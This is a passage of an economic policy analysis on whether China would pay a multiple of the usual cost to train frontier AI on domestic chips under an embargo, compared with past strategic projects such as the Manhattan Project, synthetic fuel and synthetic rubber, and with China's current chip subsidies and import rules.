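The CHIPS Act is therefore reasonable evidence that a rich democracy will spend tens of billions of dollars on security of supply. It is weaker evidence that one would accept a recurring cost. A subsidised factory is supposed to make money for its owner once it is running, but a state that trains on inferior chips has to pay the premium again with every run.

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are closer to the spending in the bill, because they are computing centres built partly to train large models. The European Commission announced the plan in February 2025, with a target of €20 billion for sites that would each have about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Even if the final sum is 50% higher, the whole network will cost less than the $40 billion needed for one leading American campus. Some of the money is supposed to come from private companies, and the plan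 assumes that Europe can buy the best chips on the market. At k = 5, the same budget would buy a fifth of the computation, and no European government has yet had to decide whether it would still want the centres at that price.

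## What have states paid for strategic projects in the past?

At its peak, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 0.4% of American national income. The same share of China's income today is about $80 billion a year, which equals the extra cost of a year of frontier research computation at k = 5. The United States has therefore already spent that share of its income on a technology it considered decisive.

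The Manhattan Project shows only how large a total bill a state will accept. Nobody was selling atomic bombs, so the United States had no cheaper source to compare with its own program. A holdout training on inferior chips, by contrast, would pay several times what its rivals pay for the same computation. States have also paid extra for substitute sources of fuel, rubber and enriched uranium. Where usable figures exist, the substitute cost about 1.5 to 5 times as much as the better source. The quantities were fairly small, though, and the extra cost came to only about 0.1% to 0.3% of national income a year.

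### The size of the largest projects

The American figures in the table come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the US Congress. The Chinese shares are rough averages over the life of each project.

| Project | Period | Cost at the time | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% in the peak year, 1944 |
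| Apollo moon programme | 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% in the peak year, 1966 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945–1949 | no reliable figure | – |
| China's Third Front | 1964–1980 | about 205 billion yuan | nearly 5% a year |
| Three Gorges Dam | 1994–2009 | about 200 billion yuan | about 0.1% a year |
| Yarlung Tsangpo dams, Tibet | from 2025 | 1.2 trillion yuan (planned) | about 0.1% a year, if they take ten years |

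The Soviet atomic bomb programme has no meaningful price, because planners set prices by decree and prisoners did much of the construction. Its workforce is a better measure of the effort. In 1950 the CIA estimated that the programme employed 330,000 to 460,000 people. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 at its peak, in a much richer country that the war had not devastated.

The Third Front is by far the largest project in the table. Mao Zedong feared an American or Soviet attack, so from 1964 China built factories, mines and railways deep in its mountainous interior. This construction took about two-fifths of the state's construction investment over some fifteen years. The remote sites made nearly everything more expensive, and many of the factories never ran well. The government closed or moved many of them in the 1980s. China therefore also paid extra for security here, although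 there is no agreed figure for how much more the inland factories cost than coastal ones.

Mao-era spending is good evidence that the Chinese state can bear an enormous cost when it fears for its survival, but the evidence is old. Mao's government directed almost all investment itself and could keep consumption low to pay for it. A similar share today would be about $1 trillion a year, and it is hard to imagine the present leadership spending that on anything short of a major war.

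China's dams are a better guide to its current peacetime spending on large projects. The hydropower scheme on the Yarlung Tsangpo river in Tibet, probably the most expensive infrastructure project under way in China, will cost about $17 billion a year if construction takes a decade. That is four times the extra cost of one final training run at k = 5, and slightly less than the $20 billion research premium at k = 2. Unlike the premium on a training run, however, the dams will earn money by selling electricity.

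### Why share of income is the better measure

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in today's money, and that of Apollo at $250 billion to $300 billion. By that estimate, the Manhattan Project cost slightly less than one leading AI campus.

The Manhattan Project cost about $0.9 billion in its peak year, or roughly $15 billion after inflation. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in an analysis for Epoch AI, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, that the same share of American GDP is now about $122 billion. The GDP-based figure is eight times the inflation-adjusted one, which shows only what the same labour and materials would cost now. It is also closer to what Americans gave up, because their economy was much smaller then.

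Share of income is an imperfect measure too, because a poor country has less to spare after feeding and housing its people, so 0.4% is a heavier burden for it than for a rich one. The measure also ignores how much the government already spends. The US government was spending nearly half of national income in 1944, so the Manhattan Project took only 1% of the federal budget at its peak. Apollo took 2.2%. China's research premium at k = 5 is 1.9% of its public spending, between the two.

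Berg and Ho estimate that Apollo peaked at 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year at today's GDP. Their figure is twice Stine's 0.4% because they count all of NASA's spending. It may also be a little high. Stine reports that Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, so if Apollo was 0.4% of GDP, all of NASA was about 0.6%.

### An AI Manhattan Project, in America and in China

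Berg and Ho estimated how large a model the United States could train if it spent as heavily as it did on NASA in the 1960s. They assume spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% of it on hardware, and a 30% annual improvement in computation per dollar. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could complete a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That is about 5,700 times the computation used for GPT-4, and about two years ahead of the trend.

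The same calculation can be done for a holdout such as China. Its GDP is about $20 trillion, based on SIPRI's figures, so 0.8% would be $160 billion a year. That would pay for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP on the best chips, or 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at k = 5, which is still about 30 times the size of Grok 4's. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, the k = 5 run would be about 16 times the size of Grok 4's.

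These figures hold only if China could buy as many chips as it could pay for. Berg and Ho make the same assumption about the United States, with some reason, because the spending roughly matches Nvidia's projected sales to American companies. Huawei's production is far below that scale.

A government could also take over chips that its companies already own. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computation without any new spending. If Chinese resources are similarly scattered, Beijing could offset most of a k of 5 this way, though only once. The companies would lose the chips they use to serve customers, so the country would still bear a cost, even if it didn't appear in a budget.

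The next table compares the bill at k = 5 with past projects, as a share of China's current GDP.

| What the state buys | Extra cost, $ billion | Share of GDP | Comparable project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 4 | 0.02% | A quarter of a year's work on the Yarlung Tsangpo dams |
| A year of research computation | 80 | 0.4% | The Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak |
| A leading campus, 2026 | 160 | 0.8% | Berg and Ho's figure for NASA at its peak |
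| A leading campus as projected for 2030 | 800 | 4% | The Third Front in an average year |

The full cost of the research, including what it would cost on the best chips, is $100 billion, or only 0.5% of China's GDP. China could pay for everything in the table except the 2030 campus without exceeding what the United States spent in the 1960s, when it was at peace with its main rival.

Spending stays at its peak for only a year or two, however. Stine notes that funding for both American projects fell as quickly as it had risen. A state that wants to keep up with a moving frontier has to pay a growing premium every year. The Manhattan Project comparison therefore works best for a holdout facing a frozen frontier, which can cut its spending after one burst.

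The Manhattan Project also shows how little a frightened government may care about cost. The first estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project eventually cost about fifteen times as much. According to Stine, congressional leaders agreed in February 1944 to give the War Department effectively unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about what the money was for. By contrast, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993, after its expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. The Cold War had just ended, and the United States faced no security threat from a rival's accelerator.

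### Paying more for a substitute

The second test is whether states have knowingly paid several times the going rate. The table summarises four cases in which a state made something at home because it had no access to the better source or didn't trust that access to last.

| Substitute | Cost relative to the better source | Who paid | How long it lasted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German fuel from coal | More than 2, possibly several times | Motorists, and companies under state pressure | 1927–1945 | Most of the army's fuel, but too little for the war |
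| South African fuel from coal | About 1.5 when oil is at $15 a barrel, and below 1 when oil is expensive | Motorists and taxpayers | Since the 1950s | About 30% of the country's fuel |
| American synthetic rubber | 3 to 5 before mass production, 1.6 to 3.6 during the war | The federal government | From 1942 | Enough rubber to fight the war, but only just |
| Iraqi electromagnetic uranium enrichment | Unknown | The Iraqi state | About 1982–1991 | No bomb |

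### German fuel from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but very little oil. In the 1920s its chemists learned to turn coal into oil by reacting it with hydrogen at about 400°C and several hundred times atmospheric pressure. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) puts the cost of the synthetic fuel at 190 marks a ton, more than double the price of imported gasoline. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) describes imports as several times cheaper, so the synthetic fuel cost at least twice as much as imports, and perhaps three times as much or more.

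The inventors hadn't expected to need a subsidy. Processing a ton of coal at Bergius's pilot plant cost 71 marks and yielded 490 to 650 kilograms of liquid fuel and lubricants, so a ton of product cost 109 to 145 marks. Stranges reports that the products were worth about twice what they cost to make. The later figure of 190 marks was 30% to 75% higher, and cheap oil had made imports harder to compete with. Germany had already committed to the technology by the time the premium became clear.

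The Nazi government itself paid little of the extra cost of making gasoline from coal. By the end of 1936 it charged a duty of 271 marks on every ton of imported gasoline, more than the entire cost of making a ton from coal, so drivers paid the difference at the pump. In 1934 the government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a price and a market for ten years in return for higher production. It forced the brown-coal companies to join a combine and pay for new fuel plants. The Four-Year Plan of 1936 required 574 million marks of outside finance, of which government credit supplied 12 million.

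China could spread the cost of inferior chips in much the same way, by forbidding its technology companies to buy foreign chips and letting them pass the extra cost on to customers and shareholders. Very little of the premium would then appear in the national budget, so the budget comparisons in the previous section are a poor guide to what the country as a whole might pay.

The money did produce fuel. Krammer reports that synthetic output nearly doubled between 1936 and 1939. According to Stranges, twelve plants made more than three million tons in 1944 and supplied most of the German military's fuel. Hermann Göring, who ran the Four-Year Plan, had promised complete independence from foreign fuel within eighteen months, but shortages of steel and labour made that impossible. The government cut its target by 15% in 1938, and production in 1940 was still about 5% below the reduced target.

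Nazi Germany built synthetic fuel plants even though their fuel cost two or three times as much as imported fuel. It got less than it wanted because it couldn't build the plants fast enough. It entered the war with enough motor fuel for about five months, on the most optimistic official estimate, and came to rely on Romanian oil. Allied bombers later destroyed much of what it had built.

### South African fuel from coal

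South Africa bought rights to German coal-to-fuel technology in the 1930s and still makes a large part of its fuel from coal. The government founded Sasol, its coal-to-fuel company, in 1950, when it could buy as much oil as it liked. It worried that a war might close the Suez Canal, and it wanted industries that would outlast its gold mines. The common claim that the project started because of sanctions against apartheid is wrong, as Sparks (2016) shows in *Between 'Artificial Economics' and the 'Discipline of the Market'*.

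Sasol's first plant opened in 1954 and had serious technical faults for the rest of the decade. The company survived because the state protected it from competition. Motorists paid a levy on fuel, tariffs raised the price of imports, and foreign oil companies had to install Sasol's pumps at their filling stations. Its managing director wrote in 1962 that making oil from coal required "artificial economics and Government protection".

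The premium depended mostly on the price of oil. Under a later support scheme, the state paid Sasol whenever crude oil fell below $23 a barrel, and it then lowered that threshold to $18, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Synthetic fuels aiding South Africa to advance its world energy role*. If Sasol needed roughly $23 to break even, its fuel cost about the same as imports when oil was at that price, and about 1.5 times as much when oil was at $15. The ratio was probably higher in the 1960s, when oil was very cheap. IISD's *Understanding the Role of Subsidies in South Africa's Coal-Based Liquid Fuel Sector* (2020) finds the same pattern more recently, with very large profits when oil is expensive and subsidies when it is cheap.

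The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 rescued Sasol by making its competitors' oil several times more expensive. A state making inferior chips can't expect the same help, because computation on the best chips generally gets cheaper each year. The current shortage of AI chips has raised some of Nvidia's prices, but it has also raised the price of the memory that Huawei needs.

### American synthetic rubber

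In early 1942 Japan captured nearly all the plantations that supplied the United States with rubber. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field, 2025) puts the loss at 97% of supply. Trucks and aircraft needed rubber for their tyres, and no other material could replace it.

Chemists already knew how to make rubber from oil or alcohol. Before mass production began, Time magazine reported that this synthetic rubber cost three to five times as much as natural rubber, which was then about 20 cents a pound. During the war the main synthetic sold for 36 cents, according to a later article in Time. Natural rubber had sold for up to 22 cents before the war and averaged about 10 cents in peacetime, so the wartime synthetic cost 1.6 to 3.6 times as much as natural rubber had. The government owned the plants, and the price may not have covered their full cost.

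According to American Affairs, the United States built 51 new synthetic rubber plants for about a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project. Production rose from 230 tons in 1941 to over a million tons in 1945. After the war, the government sold the plants to private companies, and synthetic rubber became an ordinary, profitable industry. This is the most encouraging precedent for a holdout, since practice and scale eventually removed most of the premium.

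Field is less impressed by the programme than most historians. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, so the country still depended on its stockpile of natural rubber, which had shrunk to less than 94,000 tons by the end of 1944. He argues that the stockpile would have run out if the war had continued into 1946. The shortage was partly the government's fault, because it had refused to pay for synthetic rubber while there was still time to build the plants without rushing.

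### Iraqi uranium enrichment

In the 1980s Iraq tried to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project. It sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms, which a bomb needs, curve more tightly than the heavier ones and land in a different collector. The United States abandoned the method soon after the Second World War because it needed a lot of equipment and electricity and other methods were cheaper.

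Iraq chose electromagnetic enrichment because much of the American design work was public and export controls concentrated on newer methods. There is no reliable estimate of how its cost compared with that of a better method. Iraq spent billions of dollars on its whole nuclear programme, and by the 1991 Gulf War the electromagnetic machines had produced only a kilogram or so of uranium, none of it enriched enough for a bomb. Bombing and then weapons inspectors ended the work. We can't tell whether Iraq would have succeeded with a few more years, but it was plainly willing to use a very inefficient method when it couldn't get a better one.

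### How much money the premiums came to

Ratios of 2 to 5 look like direct support for the idea that a state would accept a k of 2 to 5. But a high ratio on a small purchase is easy to tolerate, so the total matters too. Rough totals are possible for three of the four cases:

- In Germany, coal-based gasoline cost at least 95 marks a ton more than imports. On three million tons in 1944, that is about 290 million marks, or 0.2% of national income. If imports would have cost only a quarter as much as the synthetic fuel, it is nearer 0.3%.
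- In the United States, synthetic rubber cost 14 to 26 cents a pound more than natural rubber had. On a million tons in 1945, that is about $300 million to $550 million, or 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP.
- In South Africa, Sasol received 6 billion to 6.8 billion rand in price support between 1979 and 2000, according to the Mail & Guardian. That averages about 300 million rand a year, roughly 0.1% of GDP in 1990. IISD's estimate of $490 million in support for 2019, as reported by Energy Voice, is also about 0.1%.

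For China today, 0.1% to 0.3% of GDP is $20 billion to $60 billion a year, which would cover the research premium if k is between 2 and 4. If k is 5, the premium is 0.4% of GDP, somewhat more than any of these states paid for a substitute, even in a world war. The premium on a single training run is far less than what any of them paid.

These totals could have been higher. Germany would have bought more synthetic fuel if it could have built more plants, and the United States expanded its rubber programme as fast as it could. South Africa's figures also exclude the levies that helped pay for Sasol's plants. Still, no state here paid both five times the going rate and 0.4% of its income for the same project.

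### Substitutes that states refused to pay for

All four states went ahead with their projects, but governments have also turned down expensive substitutes, sometimes in the same countries. Looking only at the projects that went ahead would make almost any premium seem tolerable.

South Africa at first refused to subsidise fuel made from coal. In the late 1930s a mining company asked the government for nearly £15 million and a protected market to produce it. Sparks reports that the finance minister told the company to succeed as an ordinary business. In 1942 an official who had worked on the project admitted that storing imported oil would be cheaper. Even after founding Sasol to make the fuel, the government shelved plans in 1960 to expand production because oil was cheap and plentiful. *Synfuels from coal*, an account of Sasol's strategy, explains that the first plant was meant to establish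 the technology, while a larger second plant had to make economic sense. The government revived plans for the second plant only after oil prices rose.

The United States had several chances to prepare for a rubber shortage but took almost none of them. In 1930 Dwight Eisenhower, then an army major, proposed subsidising 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber, but nobody acted on his report. In 1940 defence officials asked for about $50 million to build synthetic rubber plants with a capacity of 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, thought this reckless and asked what he could get for $25 million. He cancelled the whole programme in February 1941, then agreed under pressure to 40,000 tons. Within five months of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the target had risen to 800,000 tons.

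The chemistry and the cost hadn't changed much in that time, but the supply of natural rubber had. Jones had also refused to pay more than 18.5 cents a pound to stockpile natural rubber, which saved little money and, Field thinks, left the country dangerously short.

Other governments stopped paying once the danger had passed. Britain's coal-to-gasoline plant at Billingham supplied the air force during the war and closed its coal operation in 1958 for economic reasons. By the time West Germany lifted the ban on making fuel from coal in 1951, its plants had switched to refining ordinary oil. The United States created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after the second oil shock, and abolished it within six years. The causes Stine lists include cheaper energy, environmental problems, poor management and opposition from the Reagan administration.

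In each of these refusals, the government could still buy the better source or expected to be able to. Premiums of about 2 to 4 didn't stop Germany or the United States when they had lost an essential supply or expected to lose it, while South Africa balked at a subsidy when oil was easy to buy. A coalition therefore has less reason to hope that a high price will discourage a holdout, because an embargo takes away the cheap alternative that made earlier governments refuse.

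Abandoned nuclear programmes complicate this conclusion. Sweden had the industry to build a bomb and worked towards one in the 1950s and 1960s, but its military leaders realised that the money would have to come from aircraft and other conventional forces. It gave up the option and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Switzerland also considered a bomb for decades but didn't build one, partly because of the cost. Neither country could buy a bomb elsewhere, but that wasn't enough to make them pay to build one.

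Cost mattered to Swedish planners partly because they had doubts about the bomb itself. They expected the United States to deter a Soviet attack whether or not Sweden had nuclear weapons, and many Swedes opposed having them. The bomb was also less urgent than fuel or tyres, since an army without those stops moving within months, whatever its alliances, while a country can remain safe for decades without a bomb.

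Frontier AI could resemble either. If Chinese leaders thought that falling behind would soon leave the country defenceless, the fuel and rubber cases would be more relevant, and a k of 5 probably wouldn't stop them. If they thought existing models were good enough for the army and the economy, they could live off a stockpile, as South Africa did in the 1960s, using the models they had already trained and the chips they already owned. A pause would make that easier, because the stockpile would lose much less of its value if nobody else was training better models.

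## What premium is China already paying?

China probably spends about $10 billion more a year on AI computation than the same amount would cost on Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that Washington licensed for sale there in 2026. That is about 0.05% of China's national income, a smaller share than Germany, the United States or South Africa paid for substitute fuel and rubber. Most of the extra money goes to running finished models. Chinese companies still prefer to train their best models on Nvidia hardware and pay a good deal to get it.

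China is paying a premium of very roughly $8 billion this year, based on the $12 billion or so of AI chip revenue that Huawei expected. At the working figure of k = 5, training on Huawei's chips costs about five times as much as on Nvidia's best chips. Training on H200s costs about 1.5 times as much as on Nvidia's best, so Huawei's chips cost about 3.3 times as much to train on as H200s. The same work on H200s would therefore have cost about $3.6 billion. Including servers and other Chinese chipmakers' sales would raise the estimate, but it should also be lowered somewhat because Huawei's chips are relatively better at running models than at training them.

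Beijing imposes this cost mostly through import rules, while the companies try to avoid it wherever it is highest.

### Keeping Nvidia's chips out

In September 2025 Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Two months later Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips.

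The H200 is a better test of Beijing's attitude, because for most of 2026 Washington was willing to let China buy it. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) explains that each sale needs both an American export licence and Chinese permission to import. American regulators began considering applications case by case in January, and by May they had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. The licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 chips per company.

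Beijing has let in far fewer H200s than the United States allows Chinese companies to buy. In July officials told leading AI companies that they could apply for some if they said how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*, 2026). The total might be below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested (Zafar, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Each company has to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026), but it can still use those chips in foreign data centres.

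By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the stockpile is equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or roughly 30% of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the chips ran as efficiently as a typical Nvidia cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about four weeks.

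Beijing's import limits on H200s are expensive for Chinese buyers. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. The limits therefore work somewhat like a 200% tariff. American controls and the worldwide chip shortage also push the price up, but Beijing could lower it at any time by letting in the chips in Hong Kong.

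Beijing's reasons include cybersecurity and the protection of Chinese chipmakers. It may worry that developers with plenty of H200s would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and that Huawei's would never catch up. This is more plausible than a worry about Huawei's sales, which can't be very urgent because Huawei has been able to raise its prices sharply. If software is the concern, Beijing is giving up computation now in the hope of a lower k later.

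### Electricity discounts, vouchers and procurement

The best-documented subsidy is for electricity. In 2025 the provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that use only approved Chinese chips, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies* puts the discounted price at 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kilowatt-hour. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* reports that technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of running Chinese chips.

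The discount makes little difference to k. Huawei's 910C system uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per FLOP as Nvidia's. If electricity is a share e of the cost of training on the best chips, halving its price gives

reduction in k = 0.5 × 2.5 × e

For e between 2% and 10%, k falls by 0.03 to 0.13. When k is 5, the extra cost is 4, so the discount covers at most about 3% of it.

The discount did address the companies' complaint, though. They were comparing Chinese chips with the H20, a weak Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and TechChannel News reports that the Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power. At half price, the electricity for a Chinese chip costs 25% to 35% less than an H20's at full price. But the discounts are weak evidence of what Beijing itself would pay, because the provinces have plenty of power and compete with one another for data centres.

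The same provinces offered cash that could cover about a year of a data centre's running costs. By Epoch AI's figures, that is a little over 2% of the cost of building the data centre, so the cash lowers a k of 5 to about 4.9.

Cities also give smaller companies vouchers for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $90 million) of them in July 2025. That would help many start-ups, but it is only about 0.1% of the $80 billion research premium.

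Government purchasing rules come closest to an official statement of how much extra the state will pay. Since January 2026, public buyers have had to treat the price of a Chinese-made product as 20% lower when comparing bids. A Chinese product at 125 yuan therefore ties with a foreign one at 100, which is a tolerance of k = 1.25. The rule covers products from furniture to servers, so officials didn't set the 20% figure with AI chips in mind.

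| Measure | Who pays | Effect when k is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity discounts, 2025 | Provinces | Reduce k by 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Cash for data centres, 2025 | Provinces | Reduces k by about 0.1 |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers, 2025 | The city | Reduce k by less than 0.01 for a year of frontier research |
| Procurement preference, from 2026 | Public buyers | None, because it favours Chinese products only up to k = 1.25 |
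| Limits on Nvidia imports, from 2025 | Companies | Remove the cheaper choice |

Together, the subsidies cover at most about 6% of the extra cost. The state's total share is higher because it also supports the factories that make the chips, through the Big Fund and in less visible ways. Even so, Chinese companies and their customers seem to pay most of the premium, much as German motorists paid for fuel made from coal.

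### Plans for the next five years

A much larger commitment may follow. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Beijing was drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national network of AI data centres, with at least 80% Chinese technology. China's main planning agency was writing the plan, according to PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, a Hungarian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. State telecoms companies would run most of the sites, and the network would link them by 2028.

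The plan would commit the state to a large premium. Computing hardware usually makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, which would be $200 billion under the plan. If 80% of that goes on Chinese hardware and k is 5, the state would spend $160 billion on computation that would cost $32 billion on the best chips. The extra $128 billion comes to about $26 billion a year, or 0.13% of GDP. If k is 3, the premium would be about $21 billion a year. Both figures are near the bottom of the range that earlier governments paid for substitutes.

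James (2026) points out in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that the plan was only a draft and that China may not be able to make enough chips for it. The plan is also better evidence of interest in computing generally than in frontier training, because a network of sites spread across the country suits running models for many users, whereas a large training run works best with its chips in one place.

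The official language is stronger on chips than on data centres. In October 2025 the Communist Party adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in technologies including chips, machine tools and basic software. The proposals also call for using AI throughout the economy. They give no sum for either goal, but the wording suggests that ordinary commercial returns won't limit spending on chips.

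### What companies buy when they can

Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in frontier training. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects the two companies to take a larger share of AI servers as Nvidia retreats. Market share is a poor guide to what buyers prefer, however, because two governments restrict Nvidia's chips.

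Their orders are more informative. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with American export rules. At list price, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, almost three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year. The companies may have ordered so many partly because Huawei couldn't supply enough chips, but they clearly still wanted to buy from Nvidia.

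Grey-market prices allow an estimate of the premium these buyers face. At normal prices, k for H200s is about 1.5. With servers at 71% of a cluster's cost, as in IFP's breakdown, tripling their price gives

k = 1.5 × (0.71 × 3 + 0.29) ≈ 3.6

That is close to the 3.3 to 4.1 estimated earlier for Huawei's 910C. The price of smuggled or diverted H200s seems to have risen until they are no better value than Huawei's older chip. Buyers who still choose H200s are probably paying for reliability and familiar software.

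Sellers ask even more for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington doesn't allow Nvidia to sell in China. The asking price was above 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in October. If such a server holds eight chips, that is roughly six to nine times the price elsewhere and implies a k of about 5 to 7. Anyone who pays this much would presumably accept a premium as high as the one on Huawei's newest chips.

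These are asking prices, and actual sales may be cheaper. EconoTimes found a university's purchasing records from October that list two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $65,000) each. That is 42% less per chip than the server quote, although the server price also includes the rest of the machine.

In December 2026 the same three companies started to move part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, relies on four people familiar with the plans. The companies hadn't settled the amounts, though Tencent may move as much as half. They were reacting to new American restrictions that threatened their supply, so the change doesn't mean they now think Huawei's chips are as good as Nvidia's.

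This is limited evidence of how companies might behave under an embargo. They redirected their spending instead of cancelling it, which suggests they would accept a premium. But keeping a budget fixed is different from paying k times as much for the same computation. If Tencent moves half its budget to chips that cost three times as much per unit of computation, it ends up with a third less computation. To replace all of that, a state would have to add money that these companies, as far as the report shows, have not offered.

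### DeepSeek and other models trained on Chinese chips

Developers use chips at three stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computation, a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and do particular tasks. Inference is the everyday use of the finished model. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) found that Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but that none of the country's top models was known to have been pre-trained on them.

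DeepSeek is the best-known example. It failed to train R2 on Ascends and returned to Nvidia. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He was evidently willing to pay for computing, but cheaper Ascends wouldn't have fixed a training run that kept failing.

Huawei's chips have since taken on more of the work around DeepSeek's models. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei finished post-training all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). DeepSeek was not part of the team, so the project shows what the chips can do but little about which chips DeepSeek would choose.

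DeepSeek has chosen Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. On 1 December it released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on the 950 series (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepSeek reports that each card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a card that costs 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 88 days of continuous use. The company also has to pay for servers, electricity and staff, and it needs enough customers to keep the cards busy. Still, a chip that earns back its price this quickly can be a good investment even if it is several times overpriced.

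Training brings in no revenue while it runs. If DeepSeek took 1,000 of these cards from paying customers for a month, it would lose about $13 million in sales. The amortized cost of the cards for that month, including servers and networking, is only about $1.2 million. A company that is short of chips therefore has a good reason to use its Ascends for inference, where they perform relatively well, and save its Nvidia chips for training.

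Some developers have nevertheless trained entire models on Chinese chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists several, including Meituan's LongCat-2.0. ByteDance has completed pre-training for its Seed-OSS series of open-source models. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active at a time, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs.

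China Telecom's cluster is far too small for frontier work. If it ran as well as Meituan's probably did, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about fourteen years. But engineers from China Telecom and Huawei made training 15% to 30% faster by adjusting the software and the model to suit the chips. A similar gain on all Ascend clusters would reduce a k of 5 to about 4, at very little cost.

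Many of the organisations that train on Chinese chips could not freely choose their hardware. China Telecom is state-owned. The speech-technology company iFlytek has trained models on Huawei's chips since American sanctions cut it off from Nvidia, and Z.ai is under American sanctions too. In July 2026, *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Z.ai had completed a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips. Filling it would take about 700,000 910Cs, which is nearly as many chips as Huawei reportedly wants to make of one current version this year. That would probably cost more than Z.ai has, so the site is probably still mostly empty. Meituan and ByteDance are stronger evidence that a private company will accept the premium, though Seed-OSS isn't ByteDance's flagship model.

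MiniMax has tried to get by with less computation. When it launched its M4 model in December, its founder rated the model 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power. He also said redesigning the system had made it 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. That figure can't mean training became 55 times cheaper, but it shows how hard a company will work to avoid buying more computation when chips are scarce.

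### Does Beijing regard frontier AI as decisive?

Beijing's behaviour has two plausible explanations, which lead to different predictions about an embargo. It may be willing to pay heavily for AI that doesn't depend on America. Or it may be able to do without the best chips because it doesn't think having the best model matters very much.

Rakesh Kumar, an American computer engineer, takes the first view. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), he argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper, and that China will absorb any higher upfront cost, especially for military and strategic uses. Meituan's training run has since shown that he was mostly right about cost, but he asserts China's willingness to pay without giving any figures, in an article against export controls. He also thought that the benefits of the best models might be levelling off, which would make the premium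 less important, but they haven't.

The second explanation fits China's spending better. The draft data-centre plan comes to $59 billion a year, while America's largest technology companies are spending nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Private Chinese investment narrows the gap a little. Alibaba, for example, promised 380 billion yuan over three years in February 2025, or about $19 billion a year. Even if the two sums don't overlap, together they are only about a ninth of the American total.

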